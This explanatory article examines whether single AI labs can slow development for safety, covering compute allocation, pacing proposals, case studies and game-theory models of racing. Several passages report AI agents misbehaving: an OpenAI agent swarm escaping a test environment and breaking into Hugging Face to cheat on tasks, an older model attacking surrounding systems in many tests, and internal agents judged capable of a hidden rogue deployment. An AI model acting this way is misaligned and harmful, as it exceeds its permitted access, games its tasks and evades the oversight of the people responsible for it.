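# Slowing one AI company or the whole field: safety-over-speed decisions by single labs and their limits

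## One company's pace and the pace of the field

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Measured by computing power, the five frontier labs at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies called for pacing, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. A lab that paces its work may still release better models every year, but later than it could have.

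Any AI company can decide to slow down, but its decision does not bind its competitors, which may keep their pace or speed up. Much of the argument about slowing AI is therefore about how much one company's restraint affects the speed of the whole field.

### What a lab does with its computing power

A frontier lab's main input is computing power, or compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it uses. OpenAI's compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimated that it was by then equivalent to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

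The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts the uses of this compute into three. A lab serves customers, which means running finished models to answer their questions or write their code. It does capability research, which makes models more powerful. It also does safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. Every unit of compute goes to exactly one use, so the shares add up to one:

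$$x + s + i = 1$$

Here $x$, the research share, is the fraction of a lab's compute that goes to capability research, $s$ is the fraction for safety research, and $i$ is the fraction for serving customers. In Gan's reference case, a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

Labs differ in how they split compute between research and serving users. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on training models that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Anthropic's research share then rose further. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026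 went to research and development. Gan calculates from the same filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the bill. The other 73 percent includes free users and the company's own everyday use of its models as well as research.

Anthropic estimated that safety research took only about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure is rough because the company relied on best-effort labels of what each job was for.

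Capability research involves much more than the giant training runs that produce finished models. Those runs took only a small part of research compute at the three companies Epoch AI compared, including OpenAI, and a frontier lab also spends heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. A company that postponed one big training run but continued its experiments would probably slow down less than its announcement suggested.

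Safety work, capability research and serving customers all draw on the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool" and acknowledges that demand has historically exceeded supply. The shortage is industry-wide. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending on data centres was not buying enough compute to meet full demand. A lab that wants more compute for safety must therefore take it from customers, which reduces revenue, or from capability research, which delays the next model. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable (Anthropic warns investors that it could end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs), but they are close enough that the lab faces this choice every week.

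### Why speed bears on safety

AI products can do AI research, so a faster research department is not simply a better one, as it is in most industries. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, has begun in part. In one July week, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* records that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month.

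A second paper by Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the feedback into an equation. Let $F$ be capability, $K$ the lab's installed compute and $x$ its research share. Capability then grows at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The term $xK$ is the compute that goes into capability research. The exponent $\varepsilon$, which Gan sets at one half, expresses diminishing returns, so four times the compute gives twice the speed. The factor $\phi(F)$ is the feedback, which rises with capability because a stronger model is a better researcher. In Gan's model, it rises tenfold between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting from the first to the second at full speed takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The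 first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

Safety knowledge in the model builds up at a steady monthly rate and, unlike capability, does not speed up its own growth. A year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan assigns three quarters of the total hazard to the last three months, when capability is rising fastest and safety researchers have the least time to respond. These numbers are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but the mechanism does not depend on their exact size. If capability speeds up its own growth and safety knowledge does not, going slower means knowing more about safety at each dangerous level of capability.

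Slowing down also carries safety risks. A model in use can cause harm on any given day, and slower progress means more days at each level of capability. If nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, delay would only add exposure to harm, so slowing down makes sense only for those who expect to use the time well.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained why he had changed his mind about a slowdown. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much from the weak models of that time about how advanced systems go wrong. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also cited an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents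 escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on their assigned tasks. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet.

### Two kinds of pacing

Three questions separate the ways of slowing down: who decides, whom the decision binds, and what rivals remain free to do.

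In *within-company pacing*, one company makes a decision that binds only itself, and its managers can usually reverse it. Rivals can carry on as before, and they may also try to win over the slowed lab's customers and staff.

*Field-wide pacing* is an agreement or law that limits how fast all the companies at the frontier may develop AI. They may still compete on price, products or reliability. If the limit is the same for every lab, it is a common rule.

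Who sets the pace matters for legitimacy as well as for effect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but he asks whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei, who proposed the plan, runs the company that is currently winning. Karpf's objection would apply to a pace the companies agreed among themselves but not to one imposed by a legislature, even if both were equally slow and binding.

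One lab may slow down without slowing the field. Suppose three labs each put half their compute into capability research, and one cuts its share to a quarter. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, that lab now reaches the target capability level in 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is short because returns to compute diminish and the lab's stock of chips keeps growing. If its rivals change nothing, they still reach that level in month 18. The slower lab has made its own models less dangerous, but it hasn't delayed the arrival of the world's most capable model.

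If one company slows down, the field might even speed up. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, and when chips are scarce, any that a lab stops renting may go to a rival. A lab can avoid this by keeping its chips and moving them from research to serving customers or safety work, so how a company slows down matters as well as how much.

Conversely, a rule for all labs may slow a field in which no lab would have slowed alone. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs complete the climb in 18 months, while the common rule that best serves their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. The technology and the danger are the same in both cases. No lab would choose the slower pace on its own, because arriving early improves its odds of commercial leadership while the other labs share the added danger.

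The 69-month figure comes from a scenario in which full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and it should not be read as a forecast. Gan also set the strength of commercial competition so that racing labs would choose to put half their compute into research. The same formula for arrival dates implies that a lab taking 69 months would put less than a tenth of one percent of its compute into research, which is nearly a halt. A milder scenario would call for a less strict rule, but whenever speed benefits the individual lab and endangers everyone, there will be some gap between the pace labs choose separately and the pace they would choose together.

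### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief science officer. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

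The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace the frontier of automated AI development. In their view, the world lacks these tools and may need the option of buying time. This request was narrower than a slowdown, and someone could sign it while believing it was too early to slow down. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that survival requires coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

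The signatories are well placed to know what pressure their employers feel, but they also have something to gain from the claim that no company can slow down alone, since it excuses their own employers for not trying. An outside observer reached a similar conclusion. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin described the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week when their chief executives spoke of restraint. This is the pressure behind a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts back on safety or speeds up because the others do.

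### Three steps, from one company to the world

Amodei's September essay took its title from the employees' statement and sorted the possible measures by how many actors each one needs.

A company can act alone by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Its commitment binds only Anthropic and sets no limit on speed. Evaluators can check whether a lab keeps its promises about pace, but the lab must first make them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will not pace its development unilaterally beyond admitting the evaluators, and that its core business plan relies on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also published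 figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it would expect them to shift if there were coordination on pacing. This suggests that the company sees its present allocation as influenced by competition with other labs.

By November the company had gone somewhat further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and listed voluntary actions that he called first steps towards following that legislation. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

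The next step requires the frontier companies of the democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Whether this counts as field-wide pacing depends on which companies count as part of the frontier. All five labs on Epoch AI's list belong to American companies, so an agreement among them would cover the frontier as it stood at the end of 2025. It would not cover developers close behind them. In Epoch AI's October comparison, the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If only the American labs slowed down for a year, those developers could take the lead.

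The last step closes that gap by bringing in governments worldwide, including authoritarian ones. No rival would then be free to race, provided that each side could verify what the other was doing. Amodei counts verification among the main difficulties. He does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order and expects some to be much harder than others. In his November version of the global step, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on AI safety while maintaining its export controls. It would therefore be asking China to accept a joint limit on speed while already trying to slow China's technological progress.

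## What counts as putting safety before speed

A company can bring out a model late for many reasons. The model may have disappointed in testing, or the company may lack the chips to serve it. To judge how far a lab can hold itself back under competition, one has to pick out the delays it chose for the sake of safety. A safety-over-speed decision meets four conditions:

1. The company could have gone faster.
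2. It gave something up by going slower, such as revenue, customers or part of its lead over rivals.
3. Safety was the reason.
4. It used the time it gained for safety work.

A lab that runs short of chips, or limits a release at a government's request, has not shown that it would hold back when free to choose. A lab that postpones a product nobody was waiting for has not shown this either, because it loses nothing by waiting. Motive is the hardest condition to check, because outsiders mostly have only the company's word. They can judge it better if the company wrote down its rule before it knew which model the rule would apply to, and if they know whether the delay ended because a safety problem was solved or because a rival launched. The last condition is needed because delay without learning only adds exposure to harm.

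A slowdown that fails one of these conditions may still make people safer. A chip shortage, for example, gives people more time to prepare, but it isn't evidence of what the lab would do if it had plenty of chips and a rival close behind.

### Four ways of holding back

News reports use "pause" and "slowdown" for at least four different acts. A lab can delay the release of a finished model. It can release a model only to chosen users. It can pause or slow training, which delays the model's completion. Or it can move computing power from capability research to safety research.

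Delaying a model's release is very different from slowing development. Gan's growth equation has no term for the release date, so a lab that finishes a model in March and starts selling it in September can keep advancing at full speed in between. It might even speed up for a while, because chips that would have served the new model's customers are free for experiments. Over a longer period, the lost revenue may slow the lab down because it can buy fewer chips.

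Pausing training slows capability progress directly, though by less if the lab's experiments continue. Moving compute from capability research to safety research is the least visible act. In Gan's reference case, cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 40 would free enough to triple safety research. Because returns to compute diminish, the cut would slow capability research at any given level of capability by only about 11 percent. That figure depends on Gan's assumed exponent of one half, but with any diminishing returns a lab loses proportionally less speed than compute.

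### A withheld model can still do research

Labs use their own models heavily, often before anyone else can. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. By June 2026, Quartz reported, Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the code contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In an internal survey of 130 employees that March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it.

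Such estimates deserve caution, because people judge their own productivity badly and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company exactly what question had produced a similar figure for its Mythos model, and how long people had spent answering it. But even a much smaller gain would mean that a model can speed up its maker's research before the public has access to it.

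Delaying a model's release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not stop an agent from misbehaving on the lab's own computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. In early 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with information on how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge.

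### Three early cases and a hurried one

OpenAI made the best-known early decision of this kind with GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 it released a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). OpenAI could have released everything at once, but it said at the time that it was concerned about malicious uses such as fake news. Some researchers called the warning hype. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It used the delay for safety work. Partner universities studied misuse and bias, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. In its November note, *GPT-2: 1.5B Release*, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

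The sacrifice, however, was small. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost some goodwill among researchers but no revenue. OpenAI did not slow its research either. By May 2020 it had described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

Anthropic gave up more by holding back its first Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It did not want to speed up AI progress by showing what such a model could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won a mass audience, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost the chance to be first with a popular chatbot.

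Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude comes close to meeting all four conditions, with two reservations. Nobody knew in mid-2022 how large the market for chatbots would be, so Anthropic may have given up much more than it intended to. The company also said it released Claude once the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed, so the delay ended when others caught up, and Anthropic continued its research in the meantime.

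OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), its account of the model's risks, OpenAI said it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI wrote that it took this long partly because it worried that an early launch would intensify racing between labs. It also asked forecasters how the launch might affect that race. They predicted that the launch would accelerate the race less if OpenAI waited another six months, but OpenAI released the model without that further delay.

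OpenAI did not slow down across the board during those months. It released ChatGPT, built on an older model, and that release did more to start the race than GPT-4's delay did to slow it. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, a month before the official launch. Some of the work on GPT-4 also made it more useful, and a company would have done that part for commercial reasons. The delay meets the criterion for how the time was used and partly meets the one for motive. It is harder to establish how much OpenAI gave up, because nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have launched GPT-4.

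Two years later, in April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's point about automation is plausible, since software can run in hours what took people weeks, and a short test is not necessarily a bad one. But METR, an outside tester that evaluated OpenAI's o3 model that month, wrote that it had worked in a relatively short time with only simple tools around the model, and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. Automation at OpenAI does not address the outside testers' lack of time. The episode is consistent with a decision to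 put speed before safety, though the evidence about motive comes from unnamed people.

### Mythos, Astra and the August lull

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also said it would not release that version generally. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and the organisations used the time for security work.

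It is less certain that Anthropic could have gone faster. The newsletter issue *AI #162: Visions of Mythos*, written just after a leak revealed the model, described it as so expensive to run that cost was plausibly holding up its release, though it added that a company can charge a high price and see who pays. If cost would have kept most customers from using the model anyway, Anthropic gave up less by restricting it than it appeared to. The restriction also slowed the model's spread rather than its development.

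OpenAI went further with Astra by interrupting training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success) on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" cyber capability, roughly the ability to break into many well-protected systems without human help. It therefore paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

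OpenAI kept its biggest planned training run on hold for longer. The run was still paused on August 18, the date of *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), while OpenAI used smaller runs to test the safeguards. OpenAI restarted it on August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, with access to its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

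OpenAI had the models and chips to go faster. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its new monitoring system, which checks what models do during training and testing, will keep using about 20 units of compute for every 100 units of model activity it watches. This is more like a permanent shift of compute towards safety than a pause.

There is also an unusually good record of how OpenAI used the time. It rebuilt the isolation around its test environments and moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. It then designed a set of tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, and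 a model may behave differently outside them, but they do address the failure that caused the pause.

OpenAI's motives for the slowdown were mixed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required it. In OpenAI's favour, it first published that framework in December 2023, long before it knew which model would reach the threshold. But OpenAI had just had an accident that harmed another company, and any firm in that position has legal and commercial reasons to repair its systems. John Strand, who owns a security company, said in Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026) that the same people had warned of the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not put them in place themselves.

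Even so, Astra meets the four conditions better than any other case from 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. But the documented full stop in reinforcement learning lasted only two weeks, and the rest was a partial slowdown that lasted some weeks more.

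Astra's delay came in a quiet month. On August 19, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a yellow flag, when nobody may overtake, though he noted that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down. He suggested that the labs might be frightened by what they saw in their newest models, might be trying to limit spending before going public, or might have run out of compute. He thought Google had fallen behind for separate reasons, some mix of internal politics and lack of focus.

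The lull as a whole may therefore not have been anyone's decision. OpenAI chose its part and documented that decision, but for the other companies, a gap between releases is weak evidence that work slowed, and even weaker evidence that they slowed it for safety.

### Anthropic's sacrifices and METR's measurement

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The first Claude is a good example, and Mythos Preview may be another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

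The word "commercial" matters because a lab can lose revenue and market position by withholding a model while its research continues at full speed. Amodei's sentence can therefore be true of a company that has never slowed its development.

METR's measurements suggest that Anthropic's development had sped up. METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

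The estimate relies partly on a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and recent internal models helped to raise it to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so someone who watched only public releases would have seen less of the acceleration.

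METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not carry over to messier real-world work.

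The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic went through the same one-off change, and its pace need not keep rising. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, because it found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Both sides agree that Anthropic sped up, but they disagree about why and whether it will continue to.

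The estimate mostly covers work done before Amodei called for a slowdown, so it does not prove that a promise was broken. The summary of the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly "despite" Amodei's calls to slow down. But *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that he published his call on September 12, a month after METR's visit began. All but about seven weeks of the year that METR compared with the earlier period came before the essay. The models METR measured in October also reflected months of earlier work, so even a sharp slowdown in mid-September would barely have affected the estimate.

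Anthropic also had not promised to slow down alone, so METR's estimate cannot show that it broke its word. The estimate does count against any suggestion that the company's earlier sacrifices had resulted in slower development. Development may have been faster without them, but we cannot tell that from a trend line.

The estimate is most useful as a baseline. If Anthropic or the whole industry slows down, a second measurement in 2027 could detect the slowdown, provided it includes unreleased models and covers enough months after the change. Outsiders would still depend on what the company lets them see. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

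In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

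## Why competition makes each lab go faster than it would choose

Anthropic was speeding up in the same year that its chief executive came to favour the whole field moving more slowly. The two are consistent because a company chooses only its own pace, and its best response to fast rivals may be a pace that nobody would choose for the whole field.

Competition speeds up most industries, usually to their customers' benefit. A phone maker that rushes out a faulty phone pays for repairs and loses buyers, so it has a reason not to hurry too much. When phone makers undercut each other's prices, they earn less, but customers keep the difference. A race to the bottom, by contrast, leaves all the companies at greater risk than they would choose if they decided together. Much of the harm from one company's haste falls on other people, so the company has too little reason to be careful, and customers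 don't gain from the lost safety as they do from lower prices.

Customers benefit from better AI models, and a slower field makes them wait, so competition between labs isn't automatically a race to the bottom. Whether it is one depends on how much danger the labs' speed adds, and most of the formal results also depend on that quantity.

### Two labs and four outcomes

In this example, two equally capable labs can each slow down or race. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for each lab, counting everything that lab cares about.

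| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Lab A does better by racing in both cases, and Lab B faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed.

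Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both labs to race. Even if Lab A fully believes Lab B's promise to slow down, it still prefers the 4 it gets from racing to the 3 it gets from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma when their employees wrote in July 2026 that no company could slow down alone.

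### When both labs share the danger

A lab that races alone gets the payoff of 4 only if it survives to benefit from winning. If its AI causes a catastrophe, the lab suffers along with everyone else. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for racing alone to 2.5 and the payoff when both labs race to 1.5.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
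| Lab A races | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 1.5, B gets 1.5 |

Now if Lab B slows, Lab A gets 3 by slowing and only 2.5 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. But if Lab B races, Lab A gets more by racing (1.5) than by slowing (1), so mutual racing is stable too. The danger would probably also lower the payoff of a slow lab whose rival races, but the result is the same for any payoff below 1.5.

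This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. A lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If Lab A thinks Lab B will slow with probability $q$, slowing is worth $3q + (1-q)$ and racing is worth $2.5q + 1.5(1-q)$. Slowing is better only if $q$ is above one half. Two labs that both want restraint may therefore race because each sees only a 40 percent chance that the other will slow.

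People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an October meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where some participants framed recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma and others explicitly rejected that description.

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, works out where one game turns into the other. Let winning be worth $W$ to a lab, let a catastrophe cost it $D$, and let $p$ be the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds the dangerous system, everyone gets zero. A lab that builds it alone can expect $(1-p)W - pD$. It would rather hold back, provided its rival does too, when

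$$p > \frac{W}{W + D}$$

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, $p$ must exceed 50 percent for the race to be a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by this arithmetic the heads of some leading labs may already be in a stag hunt. The formula leaves out how much they would hate to lose to a rival, because it compares racing and waiting when the rival waits. That fear affects how sure they must be that the rival will wait before they slow down.

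The weak point is the ratio of $D$ to $W$. A reader of the essay objected that fast AI progress could let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Someone who believes this may value winning ($W$) nearly as much as they fear catastrophe ($D$), and would then race at levels of risk that others find absurd.

Estimates of $p$ can be equally unreliable. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes the fear among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought living under the Nazis would be better than taking any such chance. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy" because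 the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model.

### Two firms that can watch each other

Real labs can change speed at any time and react to each other, but a payoff table gives each lab only a single choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models these reactions with two firms that care only about profit. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction $g$ of the firms' maximum speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that knowledge can handle, but once it goes further, both firms face a hazard that could permanently end their profits.

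A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ when it advances at full speed and shrinks at rate $\beta$ when its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard $\lambda$, and find three cases:

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race, and lasting mutual restraint is not stable.
- If $\lambda$ lies between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable.
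- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the borders are 0.5 and 1. The middle case is again the stag hunt, where each firm would earn more if both held back. Faster safety research lowers both borders, because racing then has less advantage over the safe pace.

In this model, the two firms can sustain restraint whenever both would profit from it, because each can see the other speed up and respond at once. So they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy weakens this result, because a firm that can hide its newest AI system for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, the firms can then sustain restraint only if this delay is short. Frontier labs do use new systems internally before anyone outside sees them, so the delay is a real obstacle to restraint.

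Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, so two firms might be content to race at a level of danger that everyone else would find intolerable. Neither firm would then be going faster than it wanted, but the public would still have reason to object.

### Buying speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early formal model of the race to the bottom. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

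Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and all take the same precautions. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, each unit of the cut raises its chance of winning by $1/\mu$. Winning in a rival's place is worth $s \times e$ to it. The cut also makes disaster likelier if the team wins, which happens one time in $n$. The team stops cutting when gain and cost balance:

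$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same values, the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams halve their enmity, their chance of disaster falls to zero. Armstrong and his co-authors describe the process as a ratchet, in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by cutting further.

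The model's most surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know their own skill, and it is the same if they know each other's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

This result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes restraint harder because the two models let competitors use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't react later, so they can use information only to judge how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond when a rival abandons restraint. Knowing a rival's position is therefore more useful for safety when labs can adjust their speed in response.

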